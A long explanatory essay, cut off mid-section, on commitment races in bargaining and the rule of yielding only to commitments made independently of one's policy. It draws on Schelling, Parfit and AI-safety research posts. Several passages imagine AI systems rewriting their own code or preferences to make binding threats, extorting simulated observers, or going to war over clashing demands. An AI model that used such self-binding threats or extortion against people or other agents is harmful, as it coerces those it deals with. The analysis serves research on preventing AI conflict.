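# Verifying whether a counterpart's commitment was made independently of one's own policy

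## Commitments, commitment races and ignoring commitments aimed at oneself

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step that binds an agent to a later action or leaves it worse off if it does something else. People and organisations commit themselves to win concessions, because once one side can no longer retreat, the other must give way or go without a deal. An agent that always gives way invites others to commit against it, but one that never does will sooner or later meet a counterpart that had already bound itself, and both will lose. Writers on decision theory and on conflict between AI systems have discussed yielding only to commitments that the counterpart made for reasons other than how one would respond. An agent that does this has to find out when and why a counterpart committed, and the counterpart may have good reason to lie about both.

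### Binding oneself

The standard account comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* first appeared in 1960. Most bargains leave a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. At any price in that range, at least one side would have conceded more, and the other side knows it, so nothing in the situation determines the price. A commitment can determine it. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Merely announcing that limit convinces nobody, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price now costs the buyer more than $21,000 in total. The buyer would walk away instead, so a seller who sees the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house. But a commitment is weaker the easier it is to undo, and the seller could offer the third party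 a small sum to release the buyer.

The best-known illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. If one swerves, the other wins and the one who swerved looks like a coward; if both swerve, neither wins anything; if neither does, both die. In 1965 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a "skillful" player who gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses and, at high speed, throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can now see that this player cannot swerve. The Globe and Mail's *Who’s the chicken in Trump’s high-stakes game?* quotes the passage and gives Kahn's two conditions for success, which are that the other driver is watching and does not throw out a wheel at the same time.

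In a demand game, two players each name a share of $10 without consulting each other. If the shares add up to $10 or less, each player gets the share they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Schelling put a $100 version to an informal sample of 40 people, and 36 claimed exactly $50. Equal shares are an obvious choice, but the rules don't favour them over other splits that use up the $10, such as $9 and $1 or $6 and $4. At any such split, neither player can gain by changing their own demand alone.

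### Why committing first pays

Suppose one player in the $10 game can bind itself to a demand and prove to the other that it has done so. Suppose the other player best-responds, meaning that it treats this demand as fixed and makes whichever demand gets it the most money. It will demand $5 if the first player has demanded $5, but only $1 if the first player has demanded $9, because demanding more would get it nothing. The player who commits therefore chooses the split, and has no reason to choose an even one. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so bargaining ends as soon as somebody makes a firm offer.

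*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalises the point with advanced AI in mind. It describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences and do not care how their present options came about. It calls them "bullies" because they threaten others whenever they expect the target to give in without retaliating, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats themselves. When several such agents interact, each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. This is called a commitment race. Reputation usually holds this in check, since someone who expects to meet the same bully again has good reason to refuse the first time. Kokotajlo grants that most of ordinary life is like this, but worries about cases where the stakes are too high or reputation counts for too little. AI systems might also bind themselves far more easily than people can,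 by altering their own code.

The outcome of a commitment race depends on what each side knew when it committed, not on who committed first. Schelling describes a variation in which the parties bargain by letter. Each letter binds its writer when signed, but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If one party signs on Monday and the letter arrives on Thursday, it has no effect on a counterpart who signs on Wednesday. A party whom everyone knows to be out of reach of messages may even have the advantage, since nobody can deter it by committing earlier.

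Kokotajlo uses "first" and "later" to refer to what each agent has learned about the other at a given point in its own reasoning. An agent gives way to the commitments it knows of when it chooses, and it can learn of them by prediction, without receiving a message. Suppose that in January Alice predicts, from what she knows of Bob, that he will bind himself in March to demanding $9. If she best-responds by settling for $1 immediately, Bob has moved first in Kokotajlo's sense, even though an accurate record of dates would show that Alice decided two months before he did.

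The same fact makes the race dangerous, because an agent can most reliably avoid submitting to other agents' commitments by committing before it has learned much about them, which is also when it is most likely to choose badly. All the agents would do better if everyone thought for longer, but each gains by committing early.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. A policy here is the agent's full rule for what it does in each situation, including how it responds to commitments. Wei Dai set out the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In one example, someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $100. On tails, they give you $10,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains you nothing. But judged before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950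 on average, so an updateless agent pays. In bargaining, such an agent will reject a lopsided split and get nothing if refusing was part of the policy that looked best beforehand.

Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, likewise treats resolving to be updateless as a commitment in itself. This makes it harder to date such an agent's commitments, because there may be no separate moment at which it committed to a particular demand.

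### Two commitments that cannot both stand

In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each lock a successor agent into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each AI can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, so both can lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done. In the $10 game, both would then demand $6, and because the demands total $12, neither would get anything. This can happen even if neither AI is stupid or spiteful, because each is betting that its counterpart is still free to respond by demanding only $4, in which case demanding $6 would pay well.

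An escape clause may not fix this, as a footnote in the agenda explains. With such a clause, each AI would demand 60% but back down if it verified that the other had made an incompatible commitment. If one agent commits to demanding $6 unconditionally, a counterpart who has read the commitment does best by asking for $4. If the commitment includes the escape clause, the counterpart does better by locking in a demand for $9, because the first agent will then back down and accept $1. An agent that foresees this may keep its commitment unconditional, which brings back the risk of a clash.

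Good intentions do not remove the risk either. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve, early on, to resist and punish anyone who bullies them, but with slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One of them objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other goes by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When both players value every dollar alike, both solutions divide $10 equally. They come apart when the players differ. Suppose he values every dollar alike, while she values a sum of money at its square root, so that the first few dollars matter most to her. Write x for his share:

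- The Nash solution maximises x√(10 − x), which gives him $6.67.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires x/10 = √(1 − x/10), which gives him $6.18 and her $3.82.

If he insists on his $6.67 and she on her $3.82, their demands total $10.49 and both get nothing. In Kokotajlo's version, the two AIs meet many years after making their resolutions and end up in all-out war.

Some proposals aim to make clashes between commitments rarer or less damaging without establishing where a commitment came from. *Boomerang* is a protocol in which commitments do not bind during a compulsory delay. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what the others decided. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post, gives a rule for dividing a pie when both sides have committed blind to taking 51%. Each side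 destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each share x then settles at 47%, the solution to x = 49 − (51 − x)/2, so each side loses three points from a small overlap and disaster is avoided. These designs help agents who have adopted them, but offer much less against a counterpart who committed to $9 long ago and has never heard of them.

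### The independence rule

If a counterpart made its commitment independently of the agent's policy, the agent cannot change that commitment by refusing to yield, and both lose everything if it refuses. But if the agent yields to anyone who claims to have committed independently, many more will claim it.

A commitment is independent if the counterpart would have made it whatever one's policy was, and responsive if the counterpart made it because it knew, predicted or guessed how one would respond. The independence rule is to yield to a commitment only if it is not responsive.

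A comment on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* states the rule clearly. The post argues that commitment races are fairly harmless, because each side can refuse to look at the other until it has fixed a reasonable demand of its own. The comment describes a possibly fatal flaw in that argument. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to a "rock with an ultimatum", a counterpart that has made itself immovable, provided the counterpart became a rock before realising that the agent would make this exception. The agent then does better whenever it meets such a rock, and it doesn't make rocks more common, since the exception excludes everyone whom it influenced. The comment counts this as a flaw because becoming a rock would again be advantageous, at least for agents who did it without knowing that it was. Whether the rule can survive this problem is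 disputed.

Simple arithmetic shows the attraction. Suppose an agent demands $5 in the $10 game unless it decides to yield, and it meets two kinds of counterpart. Some have committed to demanding $9 and would have done so whatever the agent's policy was. The others know the agent's policy and choose the demand that pays best against it. The agent then receives the following amounts.

| The agent's policy | Against a counterpart independently bound to $9 | Against a counterpart that adapts to the policy |
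|---|---|---|
| Yield to every commitment | $1 | $1 |
| Yield to no commitment | $0 | $5 |
| Yield only to independent commitments | $1 | $5 |

If one in five counterparts is the bound type, the three policies earn $1, $4 and $4.20 on average. If nine in ten are, they earn $1, $0.50 and $1.40. The independence rule earns the most for any mixture of the two types, as long as the agent can tell them apart.

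Mistaking an adapting counterpart for an independent one can be expensive, though. Compared with never yielding, the rule gains the agent $1 each time it correctly yields to an independent demand for $9. It loses the agent $4 each time it yields to a counterpart who was adapting and would otherwise have settled for $5. One such mistake cancels the gain from four correct decisions. With demands for $6, a correct decision gains $4 and a mistake loses $1, so the rule can still do better than never yielding even if the agent is fooled fairly often.

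To tell the two sorts apart, the agent has to know when the counterpart committed. A counterpart who committed before it knew or could guess anything about the agent cannot have been responding to the agent. A dishonest counterpart might therefore backdate its commitment. But even a true date can mislead, because a counterpart can respond to a policy it has only predicted, as the case of Alice and Bob shows.

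So the agent also has to know why the counterpart committed. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer's agent answers to a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The board may have taken the figure from its budget before it knew who owned the house, or it may have chosen the figure and then adjourned because it expected this particular seller to give in. The seller sees the same letter of authority either way. In the second case the board has made a disguised commitment, which is a responsive commitment that it presents as independent.

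Union leaders who want $2 but expect management to offer $1.60 can do something similar. They stir up their members until the members would throw out any negotiator who settled for less than $2, and then truthfully tell management that they can't accept less. Schelling doubted that an observer could often tell with confidence whether someone was using such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

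## Thought experiments about natural and deliberately made ultimatums

Schelling's doubt concerned observers who cannot see why someone is committed. Philosophers and decision theorists have mostly set that difficulty aside by inventing cases in which everybody knows where an ultimatum came from, then asking whether its origin should matter.

### The bomb and the coconut

The philosopher Parfit (1984) gives an early case in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose someone says they will do X unless you do Y. Parfit calls this a warning if doing X would be worse for you but not for them, and a threat if it would be worse for both of you. A threat-fulfiller always carries out their threats, and a threat-ignorer always ignores other people's threats, both even at a loss to themselves. Everyone in the story is transparent, meaning they cannot deceive one another, and apart from these two dispositions,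 nobody does what they believe will be worse for themselves.

Two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and forces the other to work as a slave by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. Killing the bomber would not help, because the bomb explodes unless the bomber regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can become a threat-ignorer, and the bomber will see this and realize that any further threat would end with both of them dead. Parfit thinks this change is rational, since the risk is small and the gain very large. By bad luck, the bomber then forgets for a moment that the slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The former slave knows that the threat is sincere but ignores it, and both die.

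Parfit thought it was rational to become someone who would refuse, but irrational to actually refuse, because refusing was disastrous for that person and helped nobody.

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have, and at first accepted that the islander should refuse and be blown up. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) follows this view through several revisions. Gauthier first revised it to let people drop a disposition once they learn that acquiring it made their lives go worse. Parfit then changed the story so that becoming a threat-ignorer had once saved the islander's life. Acquiring the disposition had therefore benefited the islander overall, so the revised view still implied that the islander should die over a coconut. To rule out the reply that death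 is better than slavery, Parfit added a rescue party that had just landed on the beach.

Gauthier could instead require that the disposition still benefit the person who has it when they act. The islander could then rationally hand over the coconut. But a trustworthy person could also rationally break a promise whenever they would gain by dropping that disposition briefly, and Gauthier built the theory to show that keeping such promises is rational.

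An updateless agent is closer to Gauthier than to Parfit, since it will keep to a policy of refusing even at a loss. But it could have chosen a less blunt policy. The islander could have resolved to ignore every threat except one from a bomber who had really forgotten. Nobody on the island can fake forgetting, so this exception would have saved two lives. The bomber might respond by arranging to forget, perhaps with a drug. Parfit has a related case, in which a man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane so that a robber cannot usefully threaten him. The exception would therefore have to exclude any forgetting that the bomber brought about on purpose, which would make it close to the independence rule.

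It also depends heavily on transparency. In an appendix to the 1984 book, Parfit points out that real people can partly hide their motives, so they would struggle to prove that they had either disposition. Ignoring a threat when the loss is small proves little, because it may be worth taking a small loss to look like someone who would ignore a threat even when the loss was great.

Even with full transparency, the bomber's last threat is hard to classify. The bomber had forgotten the islander's new policy and would have made the threat whatever that policy was, so the threat was independent. But it was also responsive, because the bomber made it on a guess that the islander would give in.

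### The rock with $9 painted on it

A person makes every ultimatum in *Reasons and Persons*, while *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* describes one that nobody made. LDT is logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in other people's predictions of it. Updateless agents follow one version.

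In the $10 demand game, played in whole dollars, a player who simply best-responds gets $1 against a logical decision theorist who knows whom it is facing, because the logical decision theorist foresees this and demands $9. A second logical decision theorist can expect at most $5, since the game is symmetrical and two identical players cannot both average more than half. A rock with "$9" painted on it gets $9, because nothing will change the number and the logical decision theorist does best by demanding $1.

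The logical decision theorist gives way only to a natural rock that demands $9, not to a player who imitates one. If a player reads this analysis and turns itself into something that can only demand $9, or builds a robot that always does, the logical decision theorist will refuse, because it knows that the player didn't have to do this.

Natural and deliberately made ultimatums are treated differently because refusing has no effect on how many natural rocks there are. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, compares the natural case to a field that yields an "unfair" amount of grain, which nobody should turn down on grounds of fairness. But if somebody designed a robot to reject anything below $9, an agent that always gave such robots $9 would give everyone it met a reason to become one. Yudkowsky would therefore give in to them only with a limited probability.

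The post then proves that no agent does best in every problem. The proof starts from what an arbitrary agent X does against the $9 rock.

- If X always settles for $1, consider the problem of playing against X. By symmetry X itself can average at most $5 there, while the rock gets $9.
- If X sometimes asks for more than $1, consider the problem of playing against the $9 rock. X averages less than $1, while a rock with "$1" painted on it always gets $1.

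One commenter objects that this test is unfair because the opponent rewards players for how they arrive at a demand, not just for what they demand. One could just as easily invent a game that pays $100 to anyone who has never used logical decision theory and nothing to anyone who has. The post's author replies that anyone who recommends a decision theory should want to know how it performs against others who use it, so these games can't be ruled out as unfair.

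That seems right, but the proof gives nobody a reason to change their policy. It compares X with a natural rock in the same position, and an agent can't choose to be a natural rock. Another comment makes this point about designers. Someone who built a $9 rock because such rocks do well in this game would have built an artificial one, and would average slightly under $5 with it. Agents following the independence rule let a natural rock win to avoid a pointless collision, so its winnings are no objection to the rule.

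However, the example is of limited help to real agents, who would see only the number. The logical decision theorist knows the rock's origin only because it is part of the story.

### Boulders and minions

A driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, and should also swerve for a charging animal that is too stupid to have predicted anything about drivers. But if drivers swerve in these cases, other agents have a reason to pose as boulders or animals. They also have a reason to avoid modelling anyone in detail, so that nobody can accuse them of exploiting what they know.

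Defenders of logical decision theory usually answer that one should look for whoever stands to gain. A commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that the opponent is either just a rock, which gains nothing by winning, or whoever painted the number on the rock and put it there. In the second case, the game began earlier than it seemed to, and the agent should play against the painter.

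The same reasoning applies to minions. A company can staff its complaints desk with people who have no power to grant refunds and who keep their jobs by sending customers away with nothing. The clerk truthfully says that they can't help, but a customer who reasons this way will treat the refusal as the company's, just as the house seller in Schelling's example should look past the buyer's agent to the board. However, the clerk's limit could also come from a budget set without complaining customers in mind, and the clerk may not know which explanation is correct.

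Some of these defenders think you should not swerve even for someone who has never heard of you and has not tried to predict you or anyone who thinks like you. If that person turned into a boulder because they expected some of the agents they might meet to swerve, these defenders still consider it a threat.

A small calculation shows when this makes sense. Suppose that everyone accepts an even split of the $10 but only a share s of the population gives in to a fixed demand for $9. The fixed demand earns 9s dollars on average, against $5 for the even split, so it earns more only if s is above 5/9, or about 56%. If agents who reason alike make up at least 4/9 of the population, or about 44%, they can make boulders unprofitable by all refusing. A single agent among a million who reason independently can't do this, because its refusal lowers s by at most a millionth, and refusing costs it $1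 every time it meets a boulder.

Under the wider definition, an agent following the independence rule would also behave, in practice, much like one that never yields. Few people bind themselves with no idea of how others tend to respond. If that general expectation is enough to make a commitment responsive, only natural rocks and commitments made for purely internal reasons, such as a budget, count as independent.

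Warnings raise a similar problem. Tenants pay rent because the landlord would otherwise evict them and let the flat to someone who pays. In Parfit's terms this is a warning, because the landlord would be better off evicting them, and nobody thinks tenants should defy it on principle. But an agent that can rewrite its own preferences could make itself prefer the outcome it had been threatening. Its threat would then become a warning, and every check of its present motives would confirm this, even though it acquired those motives to extract a concession.

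### An exception for the ignorant

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* at first dismissed rocks as a theoretical curiosity. The post argues that anything in the real world that behaves like a rock is either as stupid as one and has no bargaining power, or was created by something more intelligent, in which case the bargain is with the creator. A powerful agent also gains nothing by turning itself into a rock if the others won't look at it until they have fixed their own demands. The post adds that agents don't need to hurry much, because an agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment and before it has computed so much that the others can no longer work out what it will do.

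On 13 April 2025, the post's author still gave this solution a 75% chance of working. Three days later, the author added a note at the top conceding that commitment races might still be a serious problem because of the solution's exception, described earlier, for rocks that committed without knowing about it.

The author writes that the exception would not make rocks more common, "at least in the first round", which may be the only one. But suppose there are more rounds, and designers copy the most successful agents after each one. Agents that committed to $9 before thinking about anyone else will have collected $9 from everybody who makes the exception, so the next round will contain more of them. The exception will then have made rocks more common, even though none of these agents was trying to take advantage of anyone.

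An agent could answer that the designers are now the ones responding to its policy, and refuse ultimatums from the counterparts they produce. It would then have to trace a commitment back through the counterpart to whatever process produced it, because knowing what the counterpart knew when it committed would no longer be enough.

The author identified the flaw while answering a commenter whose argument reaches the same conclusion. The commenter argues that an agent who refuses a rock's unfair offer is punishing the earlier decision to be unfair, even if what remains of the decision-maker can no longer decide anything. On this view, someone who turns into a rock, or into a creature with enormous appetites, changes only what the other player sees, and the refusal still punishes the decision to change.

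The commenter argues that hiding a rock's origin, even perfectly, can't work as a general practice. If most rocks in circulation are the disguised remains of unfair decision-makers, other players will know this about rocks in general, even if they can learn nothing about any particular one, so they will suspect and refuse them all. The comment calls predictions about other players "anti-inductive" when people exploit them, because the exploitation makes the predictions less accurate.

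With the earlier figures for demands of $9, the agent gains by yielding to rocks of unknown origin only if more than four in five are natural. If more than one in five were deliberately made to look natural, the agent should refuse all rocks of unknown origin.

This is a good answer to the worry that disguised rocks will take over, but a weaker defence of the independence rule. An agent that refuses every rock gives up the $1 from each natural one, which was the rule's only advantage over never yielding. Universal refusal is also unstable. Once everybody refuses rocks, nobody gains by making them, so nearly all the remaining rocks are natural and it makes sense to yield again.

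The commenter's argument also needs the refusal to influence the earlier decision. The post's author doubted that this could happen with a maker too simple to predict the agent at all, but later suggested a way it might. A complex mind's decisions may be built out of simpler procedures, and a simple mind might be able to imagine some of those and respond to them. If this conjecture is false of a particular counterpart, refusing that counterpart achieves nothing.

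### Mistaken forecasts and the symmetry between the two sides

Many counterparts will fall between a natural rock and a schemer with an accurate model of the agent. Suppose a counterpart knows little about the agent and puts the chance that it will yield at 60%. Demanding $9 is then worth $5.40 on average, which is better than the $5 from an even split, so the counterpart binds itself to $9. But the agent never yields to such demands, so both get nothing.

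The counterpart was unlucky, but not necessarily stupid. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, warns against assuming that intelligent agents will avoid conflict just because it leaves them all worse off. A particular conflict is worse for all of them only in hindsight. Beforehand, an agent that is uncertain about the others may judge the risk worth taking if its preferences or starting beliefs are extreme enough.

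Like the bomber's threat over the coconut, this commitment is independent on one test and responsive on the other, because it was based on a guess about the agent's policy rather than on the policy itself. If the agent yields, counterparts with optimistic forecasts will do well and have no reason to check them. If it refuses, it gives up $1 to punish a decision that its policy could not have changed. The better choice depends on whether other counterparts, now or later, will base their forecasts on what agents like this one do, since refusing would then make those forecasts less optimistic.

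A more general difficulty is that the argument for refusing threats also supports making them. An agent that stubbornly refuses expects a counterpart who examines it to see that threatening it is useless. A counterpart can use the same reasoning to threaten stubbornly, expecting the agent to see that refusing is useless. Each wants to choose without regard to the other's choice and have the other examine it and adapt.

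Parfit had noticed something like this, remarking in the appendix that a threat-ignorer can be thought of as a threat-fulfiller who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. In the island story, the slave's change of disposition works only because the bomber "foolishly" hasn't already threatened to ignore any such change. If the bomber had, becoming a threat-ignorer would have got the slave killed.

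Updatelessness doesn't settle the matter, because the counterpart can be updateless too. DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness, or conditional commitments in general, can stop agents from binding themselves without allowing for basic contingencies. But agents still have an incentive to limit how far their decisions depend on each other's, so they may still make incompatible demands. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* makes the related point that two sensible agents can choose policies that clash if they start with different expectations. Updatelessness means deciding beforehand, based on one's initial beliefs, whether to let an action depend on a piece of information. It doesn't mean being afraid to learn that information. An agent should therefore be stubborn if it expects most counterparts to study it and adapt, but flexible if it expects most of them to be bound already.

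Some writers hope that sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same fair way to bargain. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect their bargaining procedures to be similar enough to prevent clashes when they commit under uncertainty.

The symmetry is imperfect. On Parfit's account, ignoring threats can only save a person from loss, while making them can leave a person better off than if nobody had ever changed. A threat-ignorer is therefore content with a world without threats, but a threatener gains nothing from it. Potential victims also share an interest in refusing, and the boulder calculation shows that threats can stop being worth making even if some victims give in. However, a threatener with very little to lose can tolerate a great many failures. These differences probably favour refusal in most ordinary settings, but the thought experiments cannot show by how much,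 because that depends on how many agents of each kind there are.

### Refusing to look

An agent might do better not to know about a commitment if knowing about it is what makes the agent give in. The April 2025 post illustrates this with a peaceful civilisation that simulates a hostile AI out of curiosity. The simulated AI tells its observers that it will one day simulate them, and torture them if it finds they haven't been making paperclips. They can switch the simulation off, but something like this AI may exist elsewhere. They check its code and find that it would carry out the threat, so they start making paperclips. If, before running the simulation, they had bound themselves never to concede, the AI would have had nothing to gain by threatening them.

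So the post originally advised committing first and looking afterwards. Its author was confident that a powerful agent could do this, because its counterpart would be the product of something as complicated as evolution, which the agent could easily avoid simulating. By 13 April the author was less confident, and thought it might be quite hard to think clearly about what to commit to without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it.

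A comment under *The Commitment Races problem* applies the same idea to Chicken. A driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it, so the other driver can remove the incentive by wearing a blindfold. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel. The comment then adds a laser scanner that only beeps when the oncoming car has swerved. If each driver has a blindfold and a scanner, they play the ordinary game without the temptation to remove the steering wheel.

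Kokotajlo replied that this doesn't end the race. Whether to add the scanner depends on what you expect the other driver to do, and a driver with only a blindfold may beat one who has both. If each driver thinks the other is probably using a scanner, both may go without one and crash. The commenter answered that going without a scanner helps only if the other driver knows about it, so the outcome again depends on communication.

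But an agent that declines to simulate its counterpart blocks communication in only one direction, because the counterpart can still see the agent. Kokotajlo therefore regards this refusal as a kind of commitment. The agent binds itself to act on the beliefs it already has, hoping the other side will notice and adjust, but the other side can do the same.

Refusing to look is also hard to combine with the independence rule, because an agent can't check the origin of a commitment without examining it. The agent might avoid this problem by fixing its whole policy before it looks, including the exception for independent commitments, and then looking to see whether the exception applies. The counterpart would not influence the agent's choice of policy, and the agent could still avoid colliding with a natural rock.

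The remaining case is a counterpart that puts on a blindfold before demanding $9. It can prove that it knew nothing of the agent's policy, because it deliberately avoided finding out. It may have done so out of simple caution, or because it expected agents in general to be lenient toward ignorant counterparts. To apply the rule, the agent would have to establish why the counterpart chose not to look, as well as why it demanded $9.

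## Formal definitions of an independent commitment

"Independent" has at least three plausible meanings, and whether a counterpart can show that its commitment was independent by proving it knew nothing about the agent depends on which one we choose.

### Earlier, uninformed or unchanged

Someone who calls Bob's commitment independent of Alice might mean any of the following:

- Bob committed before Alice did.
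- Bob had no information about Alice when he committed.
- Bob would have made the same commitment if Alice's policy had been different.

A budget that Bob's board fixed years ago, before anyone there had heard of Alice, meets all three conditions. Other cases meet only some of them.

Suppose a company publishes the design of Alice a year before switching her on. Alice is a negotiating system that yields to any firm demand. Bob reads the design and, the same day, binds himself to demanding $9 of the $10 that he and Alice will split. His commitment predates Alice, but he would have settled for $5 if the design had described a system that refuses such demands.

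Bob can also know everything about Alice without responding to her. He reads her code and sees that she yields, but his board had already fixed his demand at $9 for its own reasons and would not have let him take less from anybody, so what he learned made no difference. Conversely, the board might study Alice's code and then send a clerk who has never heard of her, with orders to demand $9. The board would have given the clerk different orders if it had known that Alice would refuse.

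Agents may check what a counterpart knew as a substitute for checking what it would have done, since the former is often easier. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs that can open or close channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Actual bargaining starts when each knows which single program the other has committed to, regardless of the time. A program might take into account whether the other agent looked at it before choosing its own. If Alice demanded more from a Bob who looked, reasoning that people who look usually mean to adapt, she would be wrong about the Bob whose board had fixed $9 and would miss the clerk.

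The independence rule needs the condition about what Bob would have done. Alice refuses some commitments so that counterparts have no reason to make them, and her refusal can deter only commitments that depend on her policy.

### Treating a policy as a variable

A causal model lists some variables and gives a rule for determining each one's value from its direct causes. To find out what a variable affects, one sets its value regardless of its usual causes and works out what happens to the other variables. Statisticians call this an intervention.

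Diagrams of games usually show the players' decisions but not how the players choose their policies. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) represents this choice by giving each decision an extra variable, whose value is the rule the player follows in making it. Arrows can run from one player's rule to another's, since players often choose their rules with each other's in mind. For each setting of the other variables, a "rationality relation" gives the set of rules that a player might choose. Best-responding is one such relation, but the framework also allows for players who choose at random or act against their own interests.

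Let r(a, z) be the set of rules Bob might choose when Alice's policy is a and everything else about the game is z. Her policy is relevant to his rule if r(a, z) differs from r(a′, z) for some a, a′ and z. Otherwise, there is no arrow from her policy to his rule. The framework extends easily to commitments, though it was not designed for judging them. If Bob's rule includes what he commits to, his commitment is independent when Alice's policy is irrelevant to that rule.

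*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into an experiment for identifying which parts of a system are agents. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm qualifies because it would change its prices if its customers became more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

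In the main example, a mouse on ice chooses between going left and going right. It ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it 70% of the time and going left only 30%. If the experimenter changes the 90% to 10%, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. To find every such dependence, the experimenter fixes all the variables except two, varies one of those and watches the other.

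The mouse has to be able to learn of the change before it settles on a policy. If the experimenter moves the cheese afterwards, the mouse still goes right. Both works therefore separate interventions made before policies are chosen from interventions made afterwards. This distinction is essential for commitments because if we imagine Alice changing her policy after Bob has signed, every binding commitment will look independent, since it can no longer change. We have to imagine that her policy was different before he chose, and that he could have found out. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to changes that only some players can see, which covers the clerk, whose orders depend on a change that only the board can observe.

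### Changing Alice's policy in the $10 game

Suppose Bob commits first. Alice either yields and takes whatever he leaves, or refuses and always demands $5. Three different Bobs would make the following demands.

| | If Alice yields | If Alice refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's board insists on $9 from everybody | $9 | $9 |
| Bob best-responds | $9 | $5 |
| Bob's board insists on at least $7, and he takes more where he can | $9 | $7 |

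If Alice's policy is to yield, she sees a demand for $9 in all three cases. She can tell them apart only if she knows what is in the right-hand column. The demand in the first row is independent, and the one in the second is responsive.

The third Bob would have committed in any case, but to $7 instead of $9. If Alice yields to his $9 demand, she gets $1. If she always demands $5, he still demands $7, and she gets nothing because the two demands total more than $10. She does best by accepting demands of up to $7 from him and refusing anything higher. He then asks for $7 and she gets $3. So the independence rule works better if it applies to the size of a demand as well as to the decision to commit. Alice should concede only what the counterpart would have demanded from someone who refused.

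Everything else has to stay the same when we change Alice's policy. Bob might demand $9 because Alice is rich and he thinks rich people should pay more. His commitment would then depend on her wealth, but not on her policy. If we change her policy but not her wealth, he still demands $9.

Sometimes the test has no single answer. If Alice's policy is to demand all $10, Bob gets nothing no matter what he demands, so every demand is a best response, including $9. The set of demands he might make is different from when she yielded, so her policy is relevant by the formal definition, even though he might have demanded $9 both times. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an agent with several equally good rules always picks the first in some fixed order. Real counterparts may have no such order. In that case, Alice could count a demand as independent only if Bob would have made it in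 every outcome that his way of choosing allows.

Alice also has to decide which alternative policy to imagine. If she could threaten to bankrupt any company that demanded more than $5, even the board that insists on $9 from everybody might reconsider. The formal definition makes her policy relevant if any change to it would alter Bob's, so hardly any commitment would count as independent. But if she only imagines small changes, such as refusing demands above $9.50, even a best-responding Bob will look independent. The natural comparison is with a policy of refusing, because Alice is choosing between yielding and refusing.

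### Prediction without contact

Bob's commitment is harder to classify than it first appears if he read Alice's published design, predicted that she would yield, and committed to his demand for that reason. If an engineer had secretly altered her code the night before launch so that she refused every demand, the published design and Bob's demand would have been the same. His commitment is therefore independent if an intervention on Alice's policy changes only the policy and its effects, even though he made it because he predicted that she would yield.

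*Reasoning about Causality in Games* avoids this problem by assuming that every player knows the values of the variables that matter to its choice. In the basic framework, Bob sees Alice's actual policy and responds to it. But someone who predicts a policy from its causes can respond to the prediction without being affected by the policy. If Bob had instead predicted Alice's policy from her past deals, the policy would have affected his prediction, because a different policy, adopted early enough, would have led to different deals.

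One way to deal with this is to go further back and ask what Bob would have done if the design had been different. Logical decision theorists would do something similar by changing Alice's decision procedure, which would also change every accurate prediction of her.

This works for the published design but can fail when the two sides only share a common background. Suppose Alice and Bob are AI systems trained on the same texts, which are full of stories about tough negotiators. Both would have behaved differently if the texts had been different. But Bob may have learned to demand $9 without considering how anyone would respond. His commitment is then correlated with Alice's policy without being a response to it.

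The texts might instead have taught him that systems like Alice usually give in. In that case he is responding to a prediction about her, even if he has never heard of her. We can separate the two cases by changing only Bob's belief about how she will respond, while leaving the texts and Alice's policy as they are. Bob will still demand $9 if he has a taste for it, but not if he demanded it because he expected her to give in.

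One version of the test changes Alice's policy, and the other changes Bob's belief about it. This explains why the bomber's threat over the coconut seemed both independent and responsive. Changing the islander's policy would not have prevented the threat, but changing the bomber's belief about that policy would have.

### Responding to a crowd

Bob may also respond to a population that includes Alice. Suppose he has to make the same demand of 100 agents, and 70 of them yield to demands for $9. He earns $6.30 on average by demanding $9, compared with $5 for an even split. If Alice alone switches to refusing, he still earns $6.21, so he doesn't change his demand, and his commitment looks independent of her on the policy-change test.

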